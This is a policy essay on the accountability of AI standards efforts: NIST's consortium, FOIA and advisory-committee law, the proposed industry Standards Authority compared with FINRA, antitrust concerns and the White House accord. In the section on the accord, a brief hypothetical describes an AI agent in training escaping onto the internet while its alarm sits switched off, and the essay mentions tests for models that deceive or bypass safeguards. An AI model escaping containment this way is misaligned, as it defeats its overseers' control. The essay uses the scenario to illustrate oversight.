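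In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. When auditors examine a charity, for example, they read its accounts, ask the treasurer about an odd payment and decide whether it was proper. If it wasn't, the trustees can dismiss the treasurer. A charity that only published its accounts would be transparent without being accountable.

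### What NIST publishes

In the 2023 founding notice, NIST promised that the consortium's work would "be open and transparent". NIST's older FAQ, last updated in June 2025, still included that promise. By October 2026, NIST had removed it from the page where organisations apply, but had kept most of the sentence that contained it, including the statement that the consortium will "provide a hub for interested parties".

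NIST had not published much before that either. In May 2026 FedScoop found that the agency had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, which made its work hard to follow.

That finding is slightly too sweeping. After the members' meeting in December 2024, NIST named three subjects on which members had given presentations: a template that organisations could use to report voluntarily on how they manage the risks of generative AI, ways to evaluate whether models could help people misuse chemistry or biology, and ways to protect models from deliberate misuse. Six months earlier, NIST (2024) had also covered the consortium in slides for its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, an outside panel that reviews the agency's work. But a list of subjects does not show what members disagreed about or achieved, and outsiders could not attend the December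 meeting, which BABL AI described as "member-only".

Since FedScoop's article, NIST has published an FAQ, an updated member list and the draft on documenting AI models and datasets. It does not appear to have released any minutes or a report on what the groups have done.

The contract also limits what members can release. Under the 2023 template, NIST and the members agree to protect proprietary information, so a developer can describe an unpublished safeguard to a task group without making it public. Members may not disclose results until NIST publishes the collective results, which members have 30 days to review before publication. If ten companies tried out a draft benchmark, none could announce before NIST published that its model had scored highest.

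A company can use the 30 days to check whether a chart reveals a trade secret, or to argue for gentler wording out of public view. NIST has the final say, but if it never published the collective results, the members' findings could stay inside the consortium indefinitely.

### What members may say

NIST tightened the rules further in its July 2026 guidance. Members may say nothing about the consortium beyond the three approved sentences. NIST also addresses whether a company may write "Member NIST AI Consortium" on LinkedIn or say it is excited to belong. Read literally, its answer rules out both. NIST says it "will take appropriate action" if members say more, but does not specify what action.

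Members may reshare news about the consortium only if NIST was the original source. They also have to send opinion articles to NIST, whose staff clear them with the press office. NIST gives no deadline for clearance and lists no grounds for refusal. The rule might cover only articles about the consortium, or it might also cover others, such as an article on AI policy by a professor at a member university. The narrower reading is more plausible, since the broader one would put a good deal of American commentary on AI under NIST's review.

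In 2024 NIST was much less strict about what members could say publicly. It published members' own statements about why they had joined, and BABL AI could write a post about sending a consultant to the December meeting. Under the present rules, such a post would go beyond the approved text.

This matters because members are the only people outside government who see the work from the inside. If a task group ignored a non-profit's warning about a weak test, the non-profit could complain to NIST but could not safely tell a journalist. Once NIST had published a draft, the non-profit could presumably criticise the test, as any member of the public can. But it might be the only critic who knew what the group had left out, and it could not explain how it knew.

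### The case for confidentiality

There are good reasons to keep some of this work private. A developer is more likely to admit that its safeguards failed if the admission will not appear in a newspaper or a rival's advertisement. Test questions and detailed discussions of chemical or biological misuse should stay private too.

Unfinished results can mislead too. A draft benchmark might rank models in the wrong order because of a scoring error that the task group finds a month later. NIST makes everybody wait for the collective results, which stops members from publishing only the early scores that suit them.

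The rule on public statements also has a reasonable purpose. Companies have a motive to present membership as an endorsement, and a customer might easily take "we work with NIST on AI safety" to mean that NIST had found the product safe. A set text is easy to enforce and treats large and small members alike.

These reasons justify hiding test questions, trade secrets and perhaps who said what, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding meeting dates, agendas or the names of the organisations that attended. NIST could also prevent false endorsements with a narrower rule that banned members only from suggesting that the agency had approved their products. Members could then say that they disagreed with the consortium's direction.

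### What the Freedom of Information Act can reach

The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency normally has 20 working days to decide what to release, though many requests take far longer. A requester who is refused can appeal and then sue. The Act applies to minutes, emails and drafts that NIST holds, but not to notes that consortium members keep on their own computers and never send to the agency.

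NIST can withhold records that fall under one of the Act's nine exemptions, including one for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in 2019, when it ruled that information can be confidential if the owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government on the assurance that it would stay private. A contract that protects proprietary information gives members that assurance.

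The statute on CRADAs, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, also forbids an agency to disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it gets from a partner through the research. The agency may withhold some results of the joint research for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had they come from the partner. That is a long time in this field, since test scores for a 2021 model would be of little use to someone choosing a chatbot today.

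Neither protection covers everything that happens in a task group. If a journalist asked for the minutes of a meeting on evaluation methods, NIST could black out a developer's account of an unpublished safeguard. NIST would find it harder to justify withholding the date, the agenda or a decision to drop a subject, because the Act requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

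Members' comments on a draft are a harder case. Another exemption protects advice within and between agencies, so that officials can discuss ideas frankly. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to documents that Native American tribes had sent to the Interior Department, because the tribes were arguing for their own claims to scarce water. A requester could similarly argue that a developer commenting on a test of its own products is pursuing its own interests. NIST could reply that members act as its advisers, but that would help anyone trying to prove that the consortium is an advisory committee, which has to meet in public.

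A requester also needs to know that a record exists, and it is hard to ask for the minutes of meetings that NIST does not announce. Even a lawsuit may not produce the important documents, as the Protect Democracy Project found when it sued over the separate framework for testing models with dangerous cyber abilities.

### Is the consortium an advisory committee?

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly because it worried that private interests were gaining hidden influence through the panels that advise agencies. The Act requires each panel to have a charter and a membership that is "fairly balanced" in its points of view. The agency must announce the panel's meetings, generally open them to the public and keep detailed minutes, and a federal official must attend. The agency can close part of a meeting to protect trade secrets or classified information, so the Act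 would not force a developer to describe its safeguards in public.

No court ruling or public statement by NIST appears to settle whether these duties apply to the consortium.

The argument for applying the Act starts with how NIST set up the consortium. The Act covers groups that an agency establishes to obtain advice or recommendations, and NIST founded this one, chose its members and gave it defined subjects. Some of its work also looks like advice. If the evaluation task group agreed on which scientific gaps deserve priority and told NIST, it would be making a recommendation to a federal agency.

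NIST could argue that the consortium's members are research partners, not advisers covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Its 2023 notice cited as authority the statute on cooperative research and development agreements and laws on NIST's own functions, and asked for shared projects, models and workspace as well as expertise. In a 1993 case about President Clinton's health care task force, a federal appeals court held that the Act covers people who advise as a group, but not a collection of individuals who each give their own opinion. NIST could also argue that the consortium's members advise only as individuals, since they have no vote and no collective position.

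NIST probably has the better argument for the consortium as a whole, because people who write testing software together are not advising anyone, and many of the task groups' products are templates and tools. Its argument is weaker for the evaluation group, whose main job is to set priorities, so a court might treat the groups differently.

If the Act did apply, NIST would have to rethink how it admits members, because a first-come, first-served process cannot ensure a balance of views. NIST would have to explain, for instance, why a consortium that works on measuring AI for workplaces, hospitals and banks has no labour organisation among its members. Critics might still struggle to enforce the balance requirement, since judges have disagreed about whether courts can decide what a fair balance is.

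### Who can demand an explanation

NIST explained part of its decision to change the consortium's remit. In the May 2026 notice, it cited the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Trump's AI Action Plan and an executive order he signed in January 2025. Readers can tell from these who wanted the change and on what authority NIST made it, but not why the agency stopped asking for expertise in fairness and red-teaming while still asking for it in psychometrics.

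Outsiders can ask for a fuller answer, but NIST does not have to give one. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) records a request, made under Biden, for "greater clarity" about the AI Safety Institute's mission. The request concerned the institute rather than the consortium, but it suggests that the problem began before the change of president.

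Congressional committees can call NIST's director to a public hearing and, if necessary, subpoena documents. They can also ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to investigate. Whether a committee uses these powers depends largely on who controls it. A chair from the president's party may not want to embarrass the administration, and minority members can write letters but usually cannot issue a subpoena on their own.

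Congress can also impose consequences, because it controls NIST's funding and can change the law. How much NIST spends on the consortium is unclear, so a cut aimed at the consortium might reduce funding for other work. Congress could instead make some of NIST's funding conditional on publishing the consortium's agendas and minutes, which would cost very little.

### The inspector general and the courts

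The Commerce Department's inspector general can audit NIST, demand documents and report to the secretary and Congress. An audit would be a good way to find out whether NIST admits members in the order they apply, or whether an official with shares in an AI company helped choose a test. It would probably not address whether the consortium should concentrate on safety or on innovation, because that is a political choice and an inspector general judges whether an agency followed its rules and spent money properly.

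Inspectors general can recommend but not order changes, and the president can remove them from office. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

Courts can order an agency to act, but only in a case brought by somebody with a concrete injury. A citizen who thinks the new remit is unwise has no such injury. An organisation that lost its membership for refusing to sign the amendment could more easily show one, but NIST could point out that the template let it end the membership of anyone who did not sign. Federal law requires agencies to invite comments before making most binding rules, but exempts contracts and general statements of policy. NIST would probably rely on both exemptions.

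A member could also challenge the limits on what it may say. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make health organisations adopt its position on prostitution as a condition of funding. But NIST's rule does not require members to state an opinion on a wider subject, and they accept it voluntarily to join the consortium. A court might uphold a ban on implying endorsement but reject a ban on criticising the consortium.

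### Reporting from the inside

Whistleblower laws protect NIST's own employees better than the people members send. The law forbids federal agencies to punish employees for reporting gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a specific danger to public safety. Another law protects employees of companies that hold federal contracts or grants. A CRADA is not an ordinary purchasing contract or a grant, so that law may not protect an engineer whose employer belongs to the consortium but has no other agreement with the government.

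Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects certain employees of advanced AI developers who report catastrophic risks. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

None of these laws is well suited to the most likely problem. A company that persuaded a task group to drop a test its model was going to fail might have broken no law, and an engineer who exposed this would have to show that the public was in specific danger. The engineer might manage that if the test concerned biological weapons, but probably not if it concerned misleading answers about mortgages.

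### Bills that would change this

One bill in Congress would give a consortium a basis in law. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in February by two Republicans and two Democrats, would require NIST to set up a consortium to support CAISI, with members from academia, federal laboratories, companies of all sizes and civil society. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would put CAISI itself into law under a slightly different name but, as drafted in mid-June, would not create a consortium.

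| | Senate bill (S. 3952) | House bill (H.R. 9363) |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a consortium? | Yes, within 180 days | No |
| Whom officials must consult | The consortium, at least every three months | Other agencies; also AI developers before publishing standards or guidance |
| Yearly report to Congress | What the consortium's members contributed | The centre's budget, goals and priorities, among other things |
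| Information from companies | Secret if the company that provides it considers it confidential | Secret unless the company agrees to publication |
| Progress | Still in committee at the end of August 2026 | Approved by committee in June 2026, 29 votes to 0 |

Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, reported the Senate bill's progress, and the House Science Committee reported the House vote. Each bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

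The yearly report in the Senate bill would fill the gap that FedScoop found, at least for members of Congress. The committees could publish the report, but the bill would not require them to. The bill would also require officials to consult the consortium every three months, which might strengthen the argument that it is an advisory committee by making it look less like a research project. Congress could avoid that result by writing an exemption into the bill.

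Both bills would make company information more secret. Under present law, a judge can examine a company's claim that a document is confidential and reject it. The Senate bill would leave that decision to the company. The House bill would protect information that developers and testers share with the centre for its evaluations and other duties, and would forbid any government to use it to regulate the company's related activities. The aim is presumably to get companies to share more. But if a developer told the centre about a dangerous flaw, a state regulator might not be able to act on that information.

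The House bill also requires the centre to consult developers before publishing guidance. The centre could also consult universities, customers and campaign groups, but the bill does not require it to.

A more ambitious proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was still a discussion draft in June. It would authorise $100 million a year for the centre for three years, compared with $20 million in the committee's bill. It would also protect AI whistleblowers and require periodic public summaries of audits of AI developers. Its section on the centre would not create a consortium either.

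### Who could have objected in 2026?

The change of remit is a useful test of accountability because NIST announced it publicly and some members had good reason to dislike it. Groups that had joined to work on fairness or the safety of advanced models could object in several ways, as could people outside the consortium, but few of those methods could have stopped NIST.

| Who | How they could object | What it could achieve |
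|---|---|---|
| Members | Argue with NIST, or refuse to sign the amendment | Persuade NIST, or leave |
| The public | Write to NIST or to a member of Congress | An answer, if NIST chose to give one |
| The inspector general | Investigate whether NIST broke its own rules | A public report with recommendations |
| Courts | Hear a case from somebody the change had harmed | An order to NIST, if it had broken the law |
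| Congress | Hold hearings, attach conditions to money or pass a law | A different remit, or more openness |
| The president and commerce secretary | Instruct NIST | An immediate reversal |

NIST was carrying out the policy of the people who could most easily have reversed the decision. That gives the change a democratic basis, since voters had elected Trump and his administration had published the plan. But presidential elections are an imprecise way to supervise the consortium, because they happen only every four years and few voters have heard of it.

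A member that refused to sign the amendment could lose its place, while one that signed also accepted the limits on public statements and so could not criticise the new direction in its own words. No member seems to have objected publicly, but under these rules the lack of objections is weak evidence that members were content.

NIST could have asked for comments on the consortium's remit, though the law probably did not require it. It did ask for comments on its draft templates for documenting datasets and models. In the May notice on the consortium's new purpose, it gave timetables only for applications and amendments, not for comments.

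## Would a standards body funded by AI companies be more accountable?

A standards body that AI companies funded and ran would probably be less accountable to the public than the US consortium, although it could demand more of its members. NIST answers to the commerce secretary and Congress, and anyone can ask for its records. A private body with no public supervisor answers mainly to the companies that fund it and doesn't have to explain its decisions to anyone else.

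In autumn 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning an industry-funded standards body. The plan grew out of a proposal for a body supervised by the federal government. The companies' version would be less accountable, mostly because it leaves the government out.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the original proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. He wrote that the United States could set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under federal supervision. Most of the money would probably come from industry. The body would need a lot of it to compete with AI companies for experts and pay for enough computing power to run large tests.

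The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. Its developer would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or tried to bypass its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with the national security tests.

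Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If testers found that a new model gave usable advice on making a pathogen more infectious, the developer could still release it during the voluntary stage, but would have to fix it first once the tests were compulsory. Neither NIST nor CAISI can require that.

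The proposal leaves open several questions that affect accountability. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model on Monday, release it on Friday and still follow the voluntary procedure. Hassabis does not explain who would decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory. A private body cannot keep a product off the market by itself, so Congress would probably have to pass a law. The body would also choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model, and so decide which companies it governs. Developers would help write the early tests, though Hassabis wants the body to build its own secret ones eventually.

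In the essay, Hassabis promised only that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. But in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

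Rivals, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, quickly praised the idea (Peers, *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). They had a commercial reason to want a predictable procedure. In June the government had used export controls against Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules, according to Axios. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners.

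### How the federal plan became a private one

For a few weeks the government seemed likely to adopt something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator. It would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets and supervises FINRA. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not seen it. Nobody had settled how to fund the regulator, what it would test or how closely the SEC would watch it.

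The SEC is an odd choice for this. It knows how to supervise a self-regulatory organisation, but its staff have no particular expertise in judging whether a test for biological risk is sound, so it could have caught a biased appointment or an unfair procedure more easily than a bad benchmark.

The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea (AFP, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

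Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies had not specified what enforcement powers it would have.

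OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the project exists. The claims about its name, timetable and lack of government oversight come from unnamed people, and Stan had not independently verified them. By early December 2026, the three companies did not appear to have announced a launch, nor did any major news outlet appear to have reported one, so the Authority is best treated as a plan.

The plan may also have changed. Jay Clayton, who may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation, chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how the government supervises FINRA. If he gave the Authority a formal role, he could make that role subject to public oversight.

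### What the Frontier Model Forum does not do

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta already belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum publishes reports on safety practices, supports research and gives members a confidential way to share information about threats and weaknesses. If Google discovered a new way to make chatbots ignore their safeguards, it could warn OpenAI through the Forum. But the Forum would not check whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, and it does not certify models or punish members.

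The Authority would go further by setting standards and certifying the auditors who check whether developers meet them. Certification would give it influence over auditors, since an auditor that lost its certificate would probably lose customers. Its influence over developers is much less certain. If it could do nothing when a developer ignored a standard, it might not differ much from the Forum in practice.

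### How the SEC supervises FINRA

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that gets most of its funding from fees on the firms it regulates. Brokerage firms that deal with the American public generally have to join, so a firm that dislikes FINRA's rules cannot leave and keep serving those customers. FINRA examines firms, investigates complaints and can fine, suspend or expel members.

FINRA must file each proposed rule change with the SEC, which publishes it, invites public comments and then approves or rejects it. Some routine changes, such as those to fees, can take effect at once, but the SEC may suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

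Public governors must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. This stops brokerage firms from outvoting everyone else, provided the public governors are in fact independent.

Suppose FINRA accuses a broker of charging customers for trades they never ordered. A panel hears the case, usually one FINRA hearing officer and two people with industry experience. If the broker loses, it can appeal to a FINRA council, most of whose members come from outside the industry, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC reviews the case afresh and can cancel or reduce the penalty. FINRA publishes its disciplinary decisions, and customers can look up a broker's record online for free.

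#### The Alpine Securities ruling

A court case involving Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage firm, showed how much FINRA's powers depend on this supervision. FINRA had accused Alpine of charging customers improper fees and later tried to expel it through a fast procedure. Alpine argued that FINRA, a private organisation, was unconstitutionally exercising government power.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine would probably win part of this argument. Expulsion could destroy a firm before the SEC reviewed the case, which would in effect leave the final decision to a private body. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for seeking a review had passed, but it let the rest of FINRA's case continue. The ruling was preliminary and fairly narrow, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal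 in June 2025.

The ruling would matter to the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan. A developer whose model failed could argue that the delay would ruin its launch before any official had checked the result. Congress could reduce that risk by letting a federal agency review a failure before it took effect, though the review would have to be quick. A purely voluntary body would not have this constitutional problem because it would not exercise government power.

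### The planned body beside FINRA

The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and with the Authority as the press has described it.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Generally yes, if they deal with the public | Not at first; later yes, to deploy frontier models in the US | Apparently not |
| Who pays? | Member firms | Mostly industry | Unclear; presumably the companies |
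| Who has most seats on the board? | Governors who represent the public | Independent members, according to his interview | Unclear |
| Who approves the rules? | The SEC, usually after public comment | Unclear | Apparently the body itself |
| What can it do to a company? | Fine, suspend or expel it | Later, keep a failed model off the US market | Not set out |
| Who hears appeals? | A FINRA council, the SEC, then a federal court | Not specified | Not set out |
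| Who supervises it? | The SEC | The federal government | No government body |

Like FINRA, the Authority would be funded by the industry it oversees, but it would lack the supervision that makes this funding acceptable. For example, the Authority might give developers 60 days to report a serious incident. If a federal agency had to approve the rule, a hospital association could object that 60 days was too long, and the agency could send the rule back. Under the reported plan, the association could object only to the Authority itself, which would not have to respond.

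Voluntary membership also weakens discipline. A broker needs FINRA's permission to stay in business, but OpenAI could leave the Authority and continue to sell ChatGPT. The Authority would therefore have to avoid rules that its largest members found intolerable. A company might stay to avoid public embarrassment or because its customers insisted on certified audits. A bank could require these audits in its contracts, much as it can require a supplier to follow a NIST document.

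The comparison with NIST's consortium is closer than it may seem, because outsiders learn so little about the consortium's work. But the Freedom of Information Act covers NIST and would not cover a private Authority. (It does not cover FINRA either, although the SEC publishes FINRA's rule proposals.) The inspector general could not audit the Authority, and Congress could not cut a budget it did not provide. Congress could still hold hearings or pass a law.

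The companies could make up for part of this by having the Authority's charter require a majority of independent directors, public comment on every proposed standard and a right of appeal for outsiders. But they could also change the charter later, while FINRA cannot repeal the federal law that governs it.

### Five questions about the design

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* sets out the problems a FINRA-style body would have to solve. Two of the three specialists who wrote it had held senior AI posts in government, Vinh Nguyen at the NSA and Elham Tabassi at NIST. The third, Kat Duffy, works on technology policy at the Council, a foreign-policy think tank. They wrote in July, when the government still seemed likely to supervise the body.

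They begin with independence, comparing companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank selling mortgage bonds could go to another agency if it disliked the rating. They also warn that although FINRA relies on public governors to guard against industry control, those governors' own conflicts of interest can shift over time until the board gives the public less attention.

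National security raises a problem that FINRA has never had. A body that received unreleased models from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies, and some of its findings would themselves be dangerous. It could become an unofficial branch of the intelligence agencies if it handed them everything, but if it avoided sensitive subjects, the United States might first learn of a dangerous ability from an adversary.

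The authors also doubt that other people would accept the body's judgements. Officials in Brussels or Tokyo may not want an American organisation funded by American companies to decide what is safe. Ordinary people may care more about jobs and privacy than about the dangers that companies and security agencies choose to measure. Hassabis hopes his proposed body would be a starting point for international standards, but his list of tests covers neither jobs nor privacy.

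The body's accountability would also depend on its access to models and on who tests them. Developers now decide, release by release, whether an evaluator may see a model, and they usually require a non-disclosure agreement. An independent board would not help much if the testers could examine only what a developer chose to show them. Few people can test advanced models well, and many of them work for the companies.

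A public agency would have as much trouble measuring safety as a private one. Benchmarks soon become too easy for new models, test reports often leave out the margin of error, and a certificate may be out of date because the developer has since changed the model.

#### Separate money for rules and equipment

The main proposal is to separate three jobs from the start: writing specifications, building shared infrastructure and running evaluations. Funding for the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, would come only from outside the industry. Companies would pay for common testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons.

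Under this arrangement, Google could help pay for software that runs 10,000 test questions on any model, but it would not fund the group that decides how many dangerous answers a model may give. Writing a specification also costs far less than running large tests, so a government or charity might be able to afford it.

The separation would be imperfect. Whoever builds the equipment influences what people can easily measure, and companies might build excellent tools for testing code and poor ones for testing advice on suicide. Outside funders can also have ties to the industry, since some of the charities that support AI safety draw on fortunes that include investments in AI companies. Still, a company that threatened to stop paying for equipment would have less influence over the rules than one that also paid the people writing them.

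### The cartel charge and antitrust law

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells AI systems to businesses, objects to who would be in charge. On 13 September its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed who should write them and whose interests they would protect.

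Cohere competes with these companies, so it has its own interest in the argument. Hassabis tried to address this kind of worry by exempting models below the frontier, which could include Cohere's. But customers may still come to expect a certificate from exempt companies, and a small developer whose models improved would eventually have to follow rules that its larger rivals had written.

Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, addresses part of the problem. Competitors can legally meet in standards bodies to agree on technical rules, and regularly do, but they risk antitrust liability when they use a standard to keep a rival out. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit. They won by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that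 the antitrust exemption for petitioning the government did not cover their lobbying.

A coordinated slowdown would be harder to defend than a common test. In late November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). A company is normally free to do this on its own. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their models, customers could complain that three competitors had conspired to hold back better products. Hassabis wants his standards body to be able to coordinate such a slowdown if the danger is serious enough.

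Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked in September for a narrow exemption from antitrust law that would let developers coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to protect the leading companies from competition.

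Public supervision could also reduce the antitrust risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not apply to commissions fixed by the New York Stock Exchange, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. If Congress put a federal agency in charge of the AI body's rules, developers might get similar protection. Without such oversight, they would probably be wise to let each company decide when to release a model.

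### Is self-regulation a substitute for public regulation?

Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the Treasury, makes a broader objection in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. He argues that self-regulatory organisations could be one part of AI regulation but should not replace public oversight. He worries about a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

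FINRA's history partly supports him. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm but failed to uncover his fraud, which he ran through an investment-advice business largely outside FINRA's remit. An AI standards body could have the same difficulty if it tested models before release but had no right to examine those a company used only internally. Public supervision doesn't guarantee competence either, since the SEC also missed the fraud despite receiving detailed warnings.

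Supporters of a private body can reply that AI company leaders did ask for public oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in July Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all wanted outside scrutiny before release and a body able to limit access to dangerous systems. The government did not adopt a plan, so the companies can argue that private standards are better than waiting. An industry body can also pay higher salaries than a public agency, and Hassabis expects the one he proposes to revise its tests perhaps every three months, which is much faster than NIST's zero drafts have moved.

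These are reasonable arguments for a temporary body or one that does technical work for a regulator. They are weaker if politicians treat the body as a reason not to pass a law. The founders could reduce that danger by also supporting legislation, and at least one of them does. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei called for compulsory testing by the government or licensed third parties, and for regulators who could block the release or even the training of a model. It is unclear whether Google and OpenAI would accept so much public control.

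On 10 November, the Australian government announced plans to legislate for a public regulator that would enforce safety and security duties on frontier developers, with "significant penalties" for breaches (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers would have to allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly. The government has not yet published draft legislation or defined which companies would be covered, so it is too early to say whether this will be stricter in practice.

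### The White House accord

The US administration has so far relied on a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it as a contract or a law.

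Each company agreed to four layers of checks. It must have internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into other people's computer systems. An internal team checks that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

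Suppose an AI agent in training gets onto the internet when it was supposed to be offline. The controls should detect it, and the internal team should find out how it escaped. The auditor might discover that the alarm had been switched off for a month, and the committee could order the managers to keep it on. The public might never hear about this, because under the accord the reports go to the company's board and need not be published.

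The administration and the companies set dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
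| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

Outsiders will be able to check some of this fairly easily, such as whether a company has named an auditor by New Year. It will be much harder to tell whether the controls work, since the accord has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. Three of the six are also planning the Standards Authority, which could eventually supply testing methods and certified auditors.

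#### Could the FTC enforce a promise?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the FTC may be able to enforce the accord without a new AI law because the companies made their commitments public. Federal law forbids companies to deceive customers, so a developer that advertised outside audits of all its advanced models but let the auditor see only one could be accused of deception.

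There is a precedent in privacy. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 to settle a case over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC found that it had violated the order. This route can be slow because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so it has to get an order and wait for the company to break it.

Whether the FTC could enforce a promise also depends on its wording. In the text reproduced in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, from the conservative outlet The Western Journal, the companies are "committed" to the controls and audits, which gives the FTC some basis for a case. It would be harder to prove that a company had broken its promise to "aim" to hold a committee meeting, or that controls were not "robust" when nobody had defined the word. The FTC would also have to show that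 the promise was important to customers, and its leaders would have to want to bring a case against companies that the president had just praised.

The Cato Institute itself has doubts about the government's side of the accord. Companies do not know whether a good audit would protect them from a lawsuit, or whether the government would punish a failure with export controls, as it did with Anthropic's models. This uncertainty may make companies careful, but it also lets officials be harsher on companies they dislike. If a developer never signed the accord, the FTC has no promise to enforce against it.

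### Who pays the evaluators, and what may they see?

Under the accord, each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor. The Cato Institute considers this an advantage because a company does not have to wait for the government to license one. Accounting has long worked this way, with companies paying the firms that check their books.

But financial auditors work under rules that the accord lacks. Since 2002, an American listed company's independent audit committee has had to choose the auditor, and the auditor may not sell the company most kinds of consulting at the same time. Congress also created a board to inspect the auditors. The AI accord requires the board committee to oversee the controls and make sure that problems are fixed, but does not require it to choose the auditor, so a manager whose work is under review could apparently still make that choice.

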